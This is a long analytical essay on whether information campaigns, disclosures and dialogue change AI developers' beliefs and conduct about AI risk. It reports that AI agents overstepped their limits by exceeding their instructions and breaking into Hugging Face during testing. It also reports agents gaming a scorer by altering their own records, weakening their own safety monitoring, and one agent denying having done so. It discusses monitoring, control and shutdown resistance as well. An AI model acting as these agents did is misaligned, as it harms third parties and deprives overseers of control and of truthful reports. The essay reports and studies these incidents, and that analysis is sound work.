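The causes are also likely to recur elsewhere. Other developers train models by rewarding success on tasks that a computer can grade, and they can also accidentally set an impossible task or misconfigure a test machine. Nobody outside the companies can yet say whether an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face was likely at any of OpenAI's rivals. METR's investigators did not examine this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it.

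### Serious arguments that the danger is limited

Narayanan and Kapoor hold none of these five beliefs in its crude form. They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. In their view, a new capability becomes dangerous or useful mainly when people build products with it and reorganise their work around those products, which takes time, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. This would give societies time to adapt.

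They also reject the idea that safety depends on giving a model the right goals. Companies already control unreliable people and machines, for example by limiting their access, monitoring them and installing fail-safes, and the same methods could work on AI. They would counter misuse by strengthening its targets. A bank can improve its fraud checks whether or not a criminal used AI, whereas a model often can't detect that an email it is asked to write is part of a fraud. They worry about accidents, misuse and the concentration of power, but they consider a catastrophe caused by a misaligned superintelligence too speculative to base policy on.

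The July attack provides evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents would have done much less harm if the company had limited their access and monitored them properly, which supports the case for ordinary controls. METR likewise concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in its catalogue, and that the agents it had observed were still far from able to resist a determined shutdown. But the attack happened inside a developer's own testing programme, so the slow spread of AI products through the economy offered no protection. The controls also have to keep working as the models improve. In October, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one then denied having done so (ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026)).

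The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies, often without their employers' permission, and that AI could speed up its own development inside a few companies before the rest of the economy had adjusted. The two sides mostly agree about what today's systems have done but disagree about how fast the next ones will improve and whether controls can keep up, so neither forecast is a misconception.

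LeCun's scepticism is more about the technology. He argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, do not understand the physical world and will not lead to human-level intelligence. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He expects more capable systems to use a different design, with goals and safety limits that engineers build in from the start.

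Today's models can cause harm without reaching human-level intelligence, even if LeCun is right about how to reach it. The agents in July pursued projects over several days, divided the work among themselves and broke into a real company without needing to understand the physical world. His design for future systems also offers no protection from the language models that companies are running now. So a developer who agrees with him about extinction still has a reason to invest in security.

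Other critics, including the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna in *The AI Con* (2025), think that talk of superintelligence exaggerates what AI products can do and distracts from harms such as surveillance and worse working conditions. Their objection is about which risks deserve attention, so it doesn't support a company that wants to ignore them all.

### Exaggerated beliefs about the risks

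People can also overestimate the risks. Many warnings about AI concern biological weapons, and models score well on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, randomly assigned to work with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet.

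In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. A later analysis of the combined results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable help).

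The trial contradicts the claim that a chatbot in 2025 could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It provides much less evidence about trained biologists or the stronger models of 2026. So few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Citing it as proof that AI poses no biological risk also overstates the evidence.

The Hugging Face attack has also been exaggerated. It would be wrong to describe it as an attempt to seize power or escape from human control. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents that planned to alter their own records did so to fool the automated scorer, and none wrote of wanting to fool a person. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6–12 months, and one investigator wrote on the blog Planned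 Obsolescence that the attack might be the last major warning shot. These are forecasts, and developers can reasonably reject both while accepting everything in the incident reports.

The table sorts the main beliefs by what the evidence allows.

| Subject | Contradicted | Supported | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Models only do what they are told | Agents sometimes knowingly exceed their instructions to succeed at a task | Whether future models will have lasting goals of their own |
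| Timing | All safety work can wait for the capability | Some safety research needs capable models | Whether safety work can keep up with fast progress |
| Security | Ordinary IT work is enough | Ordinary IT work would prevent many incidents | Whether companies can keep out the most capable states |
| Correction | Markets and courts will find the failures by themselves | Failures can stay hidden for months | How much stricter liability would help |
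| Other companies | One company's incident says nothing about the rest | Several developers have had related incidents | How common and how severe they are across the industry |
| Biology | Mid-2025 models made most novices competent in the laboratory | Those models gave novices no large advantage in finishing the core tasks | How much newer models help novices or experts |

Most of the statements in Field's survey of AI experts belong in the last column. For example, 43% agreed that "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated", but whether that is true depends on whose estimates the respondent had in mind and on events that have not happened. "We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly" is harder to classify. OpenAI had difficulty noticing that it needed to stop its agents, but it did stop them once it understood what they were doing, so the July attack is no evidence that they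 could have resisted a shutdown.

A campaign that told those 43% they were misinformed would be presenting one side of a disagreement as fact. Many of them know the technical literature well enough to notice, and they might then distrust the campaign even when it correctly said that AI agents have attacked companies nobody asked them to attack.

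## Information campaigns and their measured effects

A fact about AI risk changes a company's conduct only if it gets through five steps, and it can be lost at any of them:

1. Somebody makes the finding. This can take months, as it did with the message board that OpenAI's agents used.
2. Somebody publishes it. Companies may hold back details that would embarrass them, expose a weakness or help a rival.
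3. A developer notices it. A safety team may read a long technical report that the manager who sets the release date never opens.
4. The developer believes it. Readers may distrust the sender, or accept the fact but think it applies only to somebody else's company.
5. The developer acts on it. This takes authority and a reason to act, which even a worried company may lack if it expects its rivals to carry on.

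If each of the last four steps succeeds 70% of the time, 24% of findings will change what anyone does. Publicity that made the third step certain would raise that share to 34%, but it would achieve nothing if the fifth step always failed. Campaigners usually count signatures and views, which are most informative about the third step. Experimenters usually measure the fourth, and there is little evidence about the fifth.

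### What companies disclose about themselves

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack is the clearest case of a message completing all five steps. Within days, Anthropic searched its test records and found three incidents it had missed, and it later tightened its safeguards. But searching old records doesn't delay a release or let a rival get ahead, so the case is weak evidence that a disclosure can persuade a company to slow down.

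The attack also drew attention from people who can put pressure on companies from outside. In a letter published in September (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the British government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Later that month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four AI companies to give evidence. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether the law should require safety testing before release.

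Some companies also publish risk reports on the dangers of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, but the survey had too few respondents to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The review improved the argument but gave Anthropic no reason to treat the model differently.

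In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Although 1.97 is less than two, a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much lower number.

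Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### When the sender gains from the warning

A company can sincerely believe its own warning and still gain from it. Besides improving the company's image, the warning may encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. LeCun suspected such a motive when Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude.

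A warning is weaker evidence of a serious risk if the sender would probably have given it even if the risk wasn't serious. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a risk is serious, and that a company would announce it 90% of the time if it was serious and 60% of the time if it wasn't. The announcement should then raise the reader's estimate only to 27%. If the 60% were 10% instead, the same announcement should raise the estimate to 69%.

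A disclosure that hurts the sender is more convincing than one that flatters it. Newspaper readers seem to reason this way. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2011) found that endorsements of Democratic candidates influenced voters less when they came from left-leaning newspapers. By the same logic, OpenAI's account of its own agents breaking into another company should count for more than a general statement from OpenAI that AI is dangerous.

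An outside assessor does not sell the model it assesses, but it may depend on the company in other ways. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks these ties would probably disqualify METR under the independence rules for financial auditors.

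METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't simply repeat what Anthropic wants to hear. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but didn't change their conclusions. A right of veto still weakens the evidence from published reviews, because readers can't see any reviews that a company has blocked.

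Companies that accept scrutiny expose themselves to more criticism than those that avoid it. METR's *Updates* list five reviews of company risk reports from October 2025 to November 2026, and Anthropic wrote all of the reports. A reader who counted published faults might conclude that the most open company was the most dangerous, and other companies might decide to stay quiet. Wider auditing would reduce this problem. In December 2026, six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

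### The cost of redaction

The evidence most likely to convince a rival can also help it the most. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators data on how it trains models, test scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speedup came from using AI to do the research.

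Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". News about danger is hard to separate from news about rivals' progress here, because the danger is that AI speeds up its own development. A detailed explanation of how that happens could show other companies how to do the same.

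METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It also included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot judge it. That is a serious loss because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

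The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems.) Evidence that could have narrowed the disagreement about how fast AI will improve therefore stayed private.

Mowshowitz reported that the assessment still led many people to expect faster progress, and was surprised that it surprised well-informed people. Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July attack, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15–30% this year. Mowshowitz's report is one observer's impression, and nobody surveyed readers before and after they saw the assessment. People who changed their minds also had to rely heavily on METR's judgement, which would not persuade someone who shares Gyges' doubts.

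METR's estimate lost some precision as it reached a larger audience. The news agency AP (2026) summarised it in one line as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate was for well-specified tasks and ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

Redaction also affected lawmakers' opinion of the company. In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British Parliament's business committee, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. White (2026), replying for Anthropic on 4 December, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to provide the missing information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, requesting a confidential copy by 11 December and saying that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition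 ahead of public safety.

A confidential copy would let the committee check the evidence without helping Anthropic's competitors. But a sceptical researcher at one of those competitors, who may be in the best position to change how their company behaves, would not see it. An assessor with access to several companies could tell each one whether the others showed the same acceleration, while keeping the technical details secret.

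### Joint statements and scientific reviews

Joint statements are less detailed than risk reports and reach far more people. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, that asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including leading AI researchers and Elon Musk, and newspapers around the world covered it. No major developer announced a pause in response, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

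The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI did grow, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. But ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 had given Americans many other reasons to think about AI, so the polls can't isolate the letter's effect.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the pause letter, which did not bring about the pause it called for, the statement asked for no particular action, so the executives could sign it without having to delay their work.

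The statement was still useful because it showed publicly that rivals shared a concern. It also gave pollsters a standard question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with its wording in July 2023, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Neither poll asked people for their views before they saw the statement, so the figures show how many agreed with it, not whether it changed their minds. Britain announced the first global summit on AI safety eight days after the statement appeared, but ministers had already been discussing the subject with AI companies.

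The countries attending that summit commissioned a scientific review, the *International AI Safety Report*, from a group led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, and 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. The report summarises research for policymakers on what AI can do, what risks it brings and how developers can reduce them. By design, it recommends no policies, and it describes where experts disagree.

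A review like this is harder to dismiss as advertising than a company's own warning, but it may still get little attention. Less than two weeks after publication, governments met in Paris for a summit that the report was meant to inform. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told them that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. His speech shows that a government can help produce a scientific review and then set its policy on other grounds, but not whether he had read the report or disagreed with it. A second edition followed in February 2026.

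### Public campaigns

Public campaigns try to influence companies through voters and lawmakers. Team Human, which began in autumn 2026, asks people to sign a statement that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it and that countries should agree to slow it down. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe the campaign as a public movement for an international agreement. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes their newsletter, planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

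Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* advertises the support of online video creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers, including Mark Rober, with 83 million, and the science channel Kurzgesagt, with nearly 26 million. The total counts people once for each creator they follow, and a subscriber doesn't necessarily watch a video about the campaign. Ekō's *The Human Statement*, a similar petition for human control of AI, displays 340,000 signatures towards a target of one million.

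Signatures are a poor measure of changed beliefs because people who already agree are the most likely to sign. They may also agree for different reasons. The creator of the channel Joseph's Machines said he signed because AI models had hacked a real company to cheat on a test. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment and worried about critical thinking and creativity, while Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. All three supported the same demand, but only the first gave a reason directly about losing control of AI.

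The Joseph's Machines example also shows how an incident disclosure can influence people outside the field. OpenAI and Hugging Face described the attack to a fairly specialised audience, and a few months later video creators were lobbying politicians partly because of it. If those politicians passed a law, a company might have to invest in safety even if its managers had not changed their minds.

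### Experiments on messages about AI

The largest published test of messages about extreme AI risk is reported in Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about problems such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. The researchers measured concern soon after people read the headlines, so the results don't show how long the effect lasted.

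These findings are evidence against the objection that warnings about extinction distract the public from harms already happening. They don't show whether the warnings distract governments or companies, which have limited staff and money to divide between problems.

A smaller study examined a longer presentation. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Kestin and Soares asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. They matched the before and after answers of 89 people.

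The median answer rose from a band centred on 50% to one centred on 70%, and the average rose by 6 percentage points. Most people did not change their answer, and those who already knew the subject well changed theirs least.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | No change | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
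| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

These results are weak evidence that warnings work on newcomers and fail on experts. The finding about experts rests on ten people, only two of whom changed their answers, and they called themselves experts on these arguments but did not necessarily develop AI. The study also had no control group or later follow-up. Its co-author gave the talk, so listeners may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced listeners were more likely to leave early, the result would exaggerate the talk's effect.

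Other research suggests that a good argument can have a lasting effect, including on people with professional knowledge. In *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned members of the public and an elite group, which included journalists, academics and congressional staff, to read opinion articles on American policy. An article moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and much of that effect remained a month later. The elite readers moved slightly less than the public. The articles concerned policies such as taxes and transport, and readers did not stand to lose market share by agreeing with them.

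### Consensus and backfire

Telling people that experts agree is a popular way to correct beliefs about science. *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 10,527 people. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This corrected their estimates of the scientists' agreement by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Their own belief in climate change rose by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and support for public action didn't measurably increase.

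A similar message did change behavior in the Czech Republic. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 doctors for *Communicating Doctors' Consensus Persistently Increases COVID-19 Vaccinations* (2022) and found that 90% trusted the vaccines. The public's most common guess was 50%. When the researchers gave the true figure to randomly chosen members of a sample of 2,101 people, vaccination in that group rose by about 4 percentage points, and the difference lasted for the nine months of the study. People could get a free vaccine on their own, whereas one person can do little about climate change, which may explain why the vaccine message changed behavior but the climate message did not change policy views.

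AI campaigns can't cite a consensus on extinction risk comparable to the 97% figure. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability of extinction, using nearly the same question as the Harvard survey. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. A campaign could truthfully say that many researchers take the risk seriously, but not that they agree on its size. It could make stronger claims about narrower facts, such as that AI agents have broken into real companies.

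Researchers have rarely found that a correction strengthens the belief it is meant to correct, though campaigners sometimes fear this "backfire effect." Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported it in *When Corrections Fail* (2010), after some conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and none reliably backfired.

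A more likely problem is that people accept the correction and carry on as before. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood corrected misleading claims that Donald Trump had made during the 2016 election campaign. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him barely changed. An AI developer might likewise accept every fact in an incident report and still release its next model on schedule.

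### The thinner evidence about developers

Field's survey of 111 AI experts, who read randomly assigned short passages, is the closest thing to such an experiment on developers. Their opinions hardly moved, but the survey was too small to rule out a modest effect. The climate message changed beliefs by a tenth of a standard deviation at best. To reliably detect an effect of that size from a message about AI risk, an experiment that compared only the final answers of two groups of developers would need about 1,600 people in each. Asking everyone before and after, as Field did, reduces the number needed, but 111 is still a small sample.

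The choice of message may matter more for developers than for the public. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory texts on AI safety to 28 machine-learning researchers. The researchers preferred technical texts written by and for machine-learning researchers, and tended to dislike the more philosophical ones. This small pilot measured how researchers rated the texts, not whether their beliefs changed, but it suggests that a video made for a mass audience is unlikely to be the best way to persuade engineers.

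The best experiment on people with the authority to act comes from local government. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The letters were cheap, and sending them didn't put a town at a disadvantage to its neighbors. Some AI safeguards, such as checking that a test machine has no internet connection, are also cheap, and a company could adopt them whatever its rivals did. Delaying a profitable model in response to the same kind of information would cost much more.

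## Dialogue and how it changes beliefs

Someone writing a leaflet about AI risk has to guess why readers are unconcerned. One manager may think that AI models only do what people tell them, while another may have checked an earlier warning and found a mistake in it. In a conversation, each can give their reason and hear an answer to it. Two rivals who talk can also tell each other how worried they are, and each then knows that the other has heard.

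### Conversations that correct false beliefs

The best evidence on corrective conversation comes from research on conspiracy beliefs, which psychologists long considered almost immune to argument. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model each person's reasons and instructed it to argue against them. A control group talked to the model about something else.

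The conversations lasted about eight minutes on average. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Two months later, belief in the first group had not recovered.

These exact figures need some caution. In 2026, *Science* warned readers that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset (Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data, posted that September, cover 2,044 people and still show a fall of about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, who co-authored the original study of the backfire effect, said he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

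The 2024 experiments did not show why the conversations worked. People might have got tired of arguing, enjoyed the AI's politeness or trusted it because it seemed neutral. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, November 2026) reported two further experiments with 2,193 people that removed the possible causes one at a time.

| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
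| 1 | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| 1 | AI told to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Rated statement left out the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
| 1 | Participants rated their belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
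| 1 | AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

When the AI offered facts without trying to persuade, belief fell by 11.62 points, about as much as in the standard conversation. Removing the facts made a large difference. In that version, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking them to think about the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

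The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so politeness or apparent neutrality may still help a little. Most people still believed their theory afterward. Among those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it after the standard conversation in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second.

A smaller loss of confidence could still matter in a company. A manager whose confidence that a system is safe to release drops from 80% to 66% has a good reason to test it for longer, even though they still think it is probably safe.

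A single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). Most of the benefit seems to come from answering the person's own reasons rather than from the back-and-forth. Someone trying to correct a developer's belief could ask for the reasons in writing and send one well-researched reply.

The reply probably doesn't have to come from an AI. Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found similar effects when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. But few people know enough to answer whatever reasons someone gives. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and elite competitive debaters argue for British policies in text conversations. The debaters, who had each researched the topics for about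 eight hours, moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from supplying more information.

Conversation can also spread false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which AI models were told to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models substantially changed people's beliefs in both directions, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the theory. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and a later correction could undo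 the increase in belief. A company that wanted its staff to worry less about safety could use AI conversations in the same way, and employees might come away feeling well informed.

Correcting one false belief does not seem to teach people to spot the next false claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real, with and without help from a chatbot. Accuracy rose by 21% on average while the chatbot was helping. But when participants judged new items alone after talking to it, they did 15.3% worse in week 4 than at the start. Their unaided accuracy before each conversation did not change significantly, so the study is stronger evidence that people failed to learn than that the chatbot harmed them. This matters for AI developers because the facts keep changing, and a manager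 who has been talked out of one misconception may need another conversation after the next incident.

### Would it work on executives and engineers?

The people in these experiments had nothing to lose by changing their minds. But an executive who concludes that a product is too dangerous to release may lose a bonus, and an engineer may have to admit that years of work were a mistake.

The conspiracy experiments provide a rough test of whether strong attachment to a belief blocks correction, because participants rated how important the theory was to their view of the world. In 2024, belief among those who gave the highest rating fell only 5.8 points more than in the control group. In the second of the 2026 experiments, the difference from the control group was 9.8 points for people who considered their theory important and 14.7 for the rest, though the gap between these two groups could be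 due to chance. Strong attachment therefore seems to weaken a correction without blocking it, although none of these people earned a living from their theory.

Money can bias beliefs even when the sums are small. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked pairs of students to negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both students read the same evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. When they knew their side before reading, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants'. When they learned their side afterwards, the gap was about $6,900.

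In a follow-up, the researchers told some pairs of negotiators about this bias and asked them to list the weaknesses of their own case. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. An AI company could easily copy this by asking a product team to list the best reasons against its own release.

People can also sincerely believe what their jobs reward them for believing. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong found no sign that finance managers who had packaged American mortgages into securities sold their own homes in time to avoid the 2008 crash. The managers apparently weren't hiding knowledge that a crash was coming. A sincere mistake is at least open to evidence, which is encouraging for anyone trying to correct it, but these managers were mistaken despite having better information about mortgages than almost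 anyone.

Engineers also know more about AI than most people know about the conspiracy theories they believe, and many have heard the standard warnings. In the 2026 experiments, having heard counterarguments before did not make people harder to persuade unless they had found those counterarguments weak. People who were not persuaded often complained that the AI's answers lacked depth or evidence. An engineer who has dismissed a vague warning about AI might respond better to a detailed incident report, especially one that includes the records needed to check it.

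The conspiracy experiments also dealt with claims that the evidence contradicts, so they are weak evidence about whether conversation can settle an open disagreement, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100.

### Two long discussions about AI risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 80 experts on threats to humanity and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. They offered rewards for persuasive arguments as well as for accurate forecasts.

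The AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their record since then doesn't show which group to trust. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

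Critics of the tournament thought participants had not engaged with one another enough, or that it had lacked people who could make a good case for AI risk. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would bring their views closer.

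Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks discussing AI with 11 people who were worried about it. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read background material on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

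| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
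| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but only one of the six clearly credited a better understanding of an argument about the risk. Three pointed to the outside world, where governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (Another raised theirs only to fix a typing error.)

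Participants suggested about 250 cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate of the risk. They wanted questions that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic's estimate and a typical concerned participant's from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

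### Why the estimates hardly moved

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side's summary of the other's best arguments closely matched what the other side had written. Some participants still felt misunderstood by the other group, and people may be able to summarise an argument without fully understanding it. But after 80 hours, it's unlikely that the two sides disagreed because they hadn't explained their views enough.

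The two groups started from different assumptions about what usually happens. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and noted how many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. The concerned group thought that more intelligent species had often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, so they considered survival the outcome that needed explaining. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that this might not reflect a general preference for theory, since anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on it.

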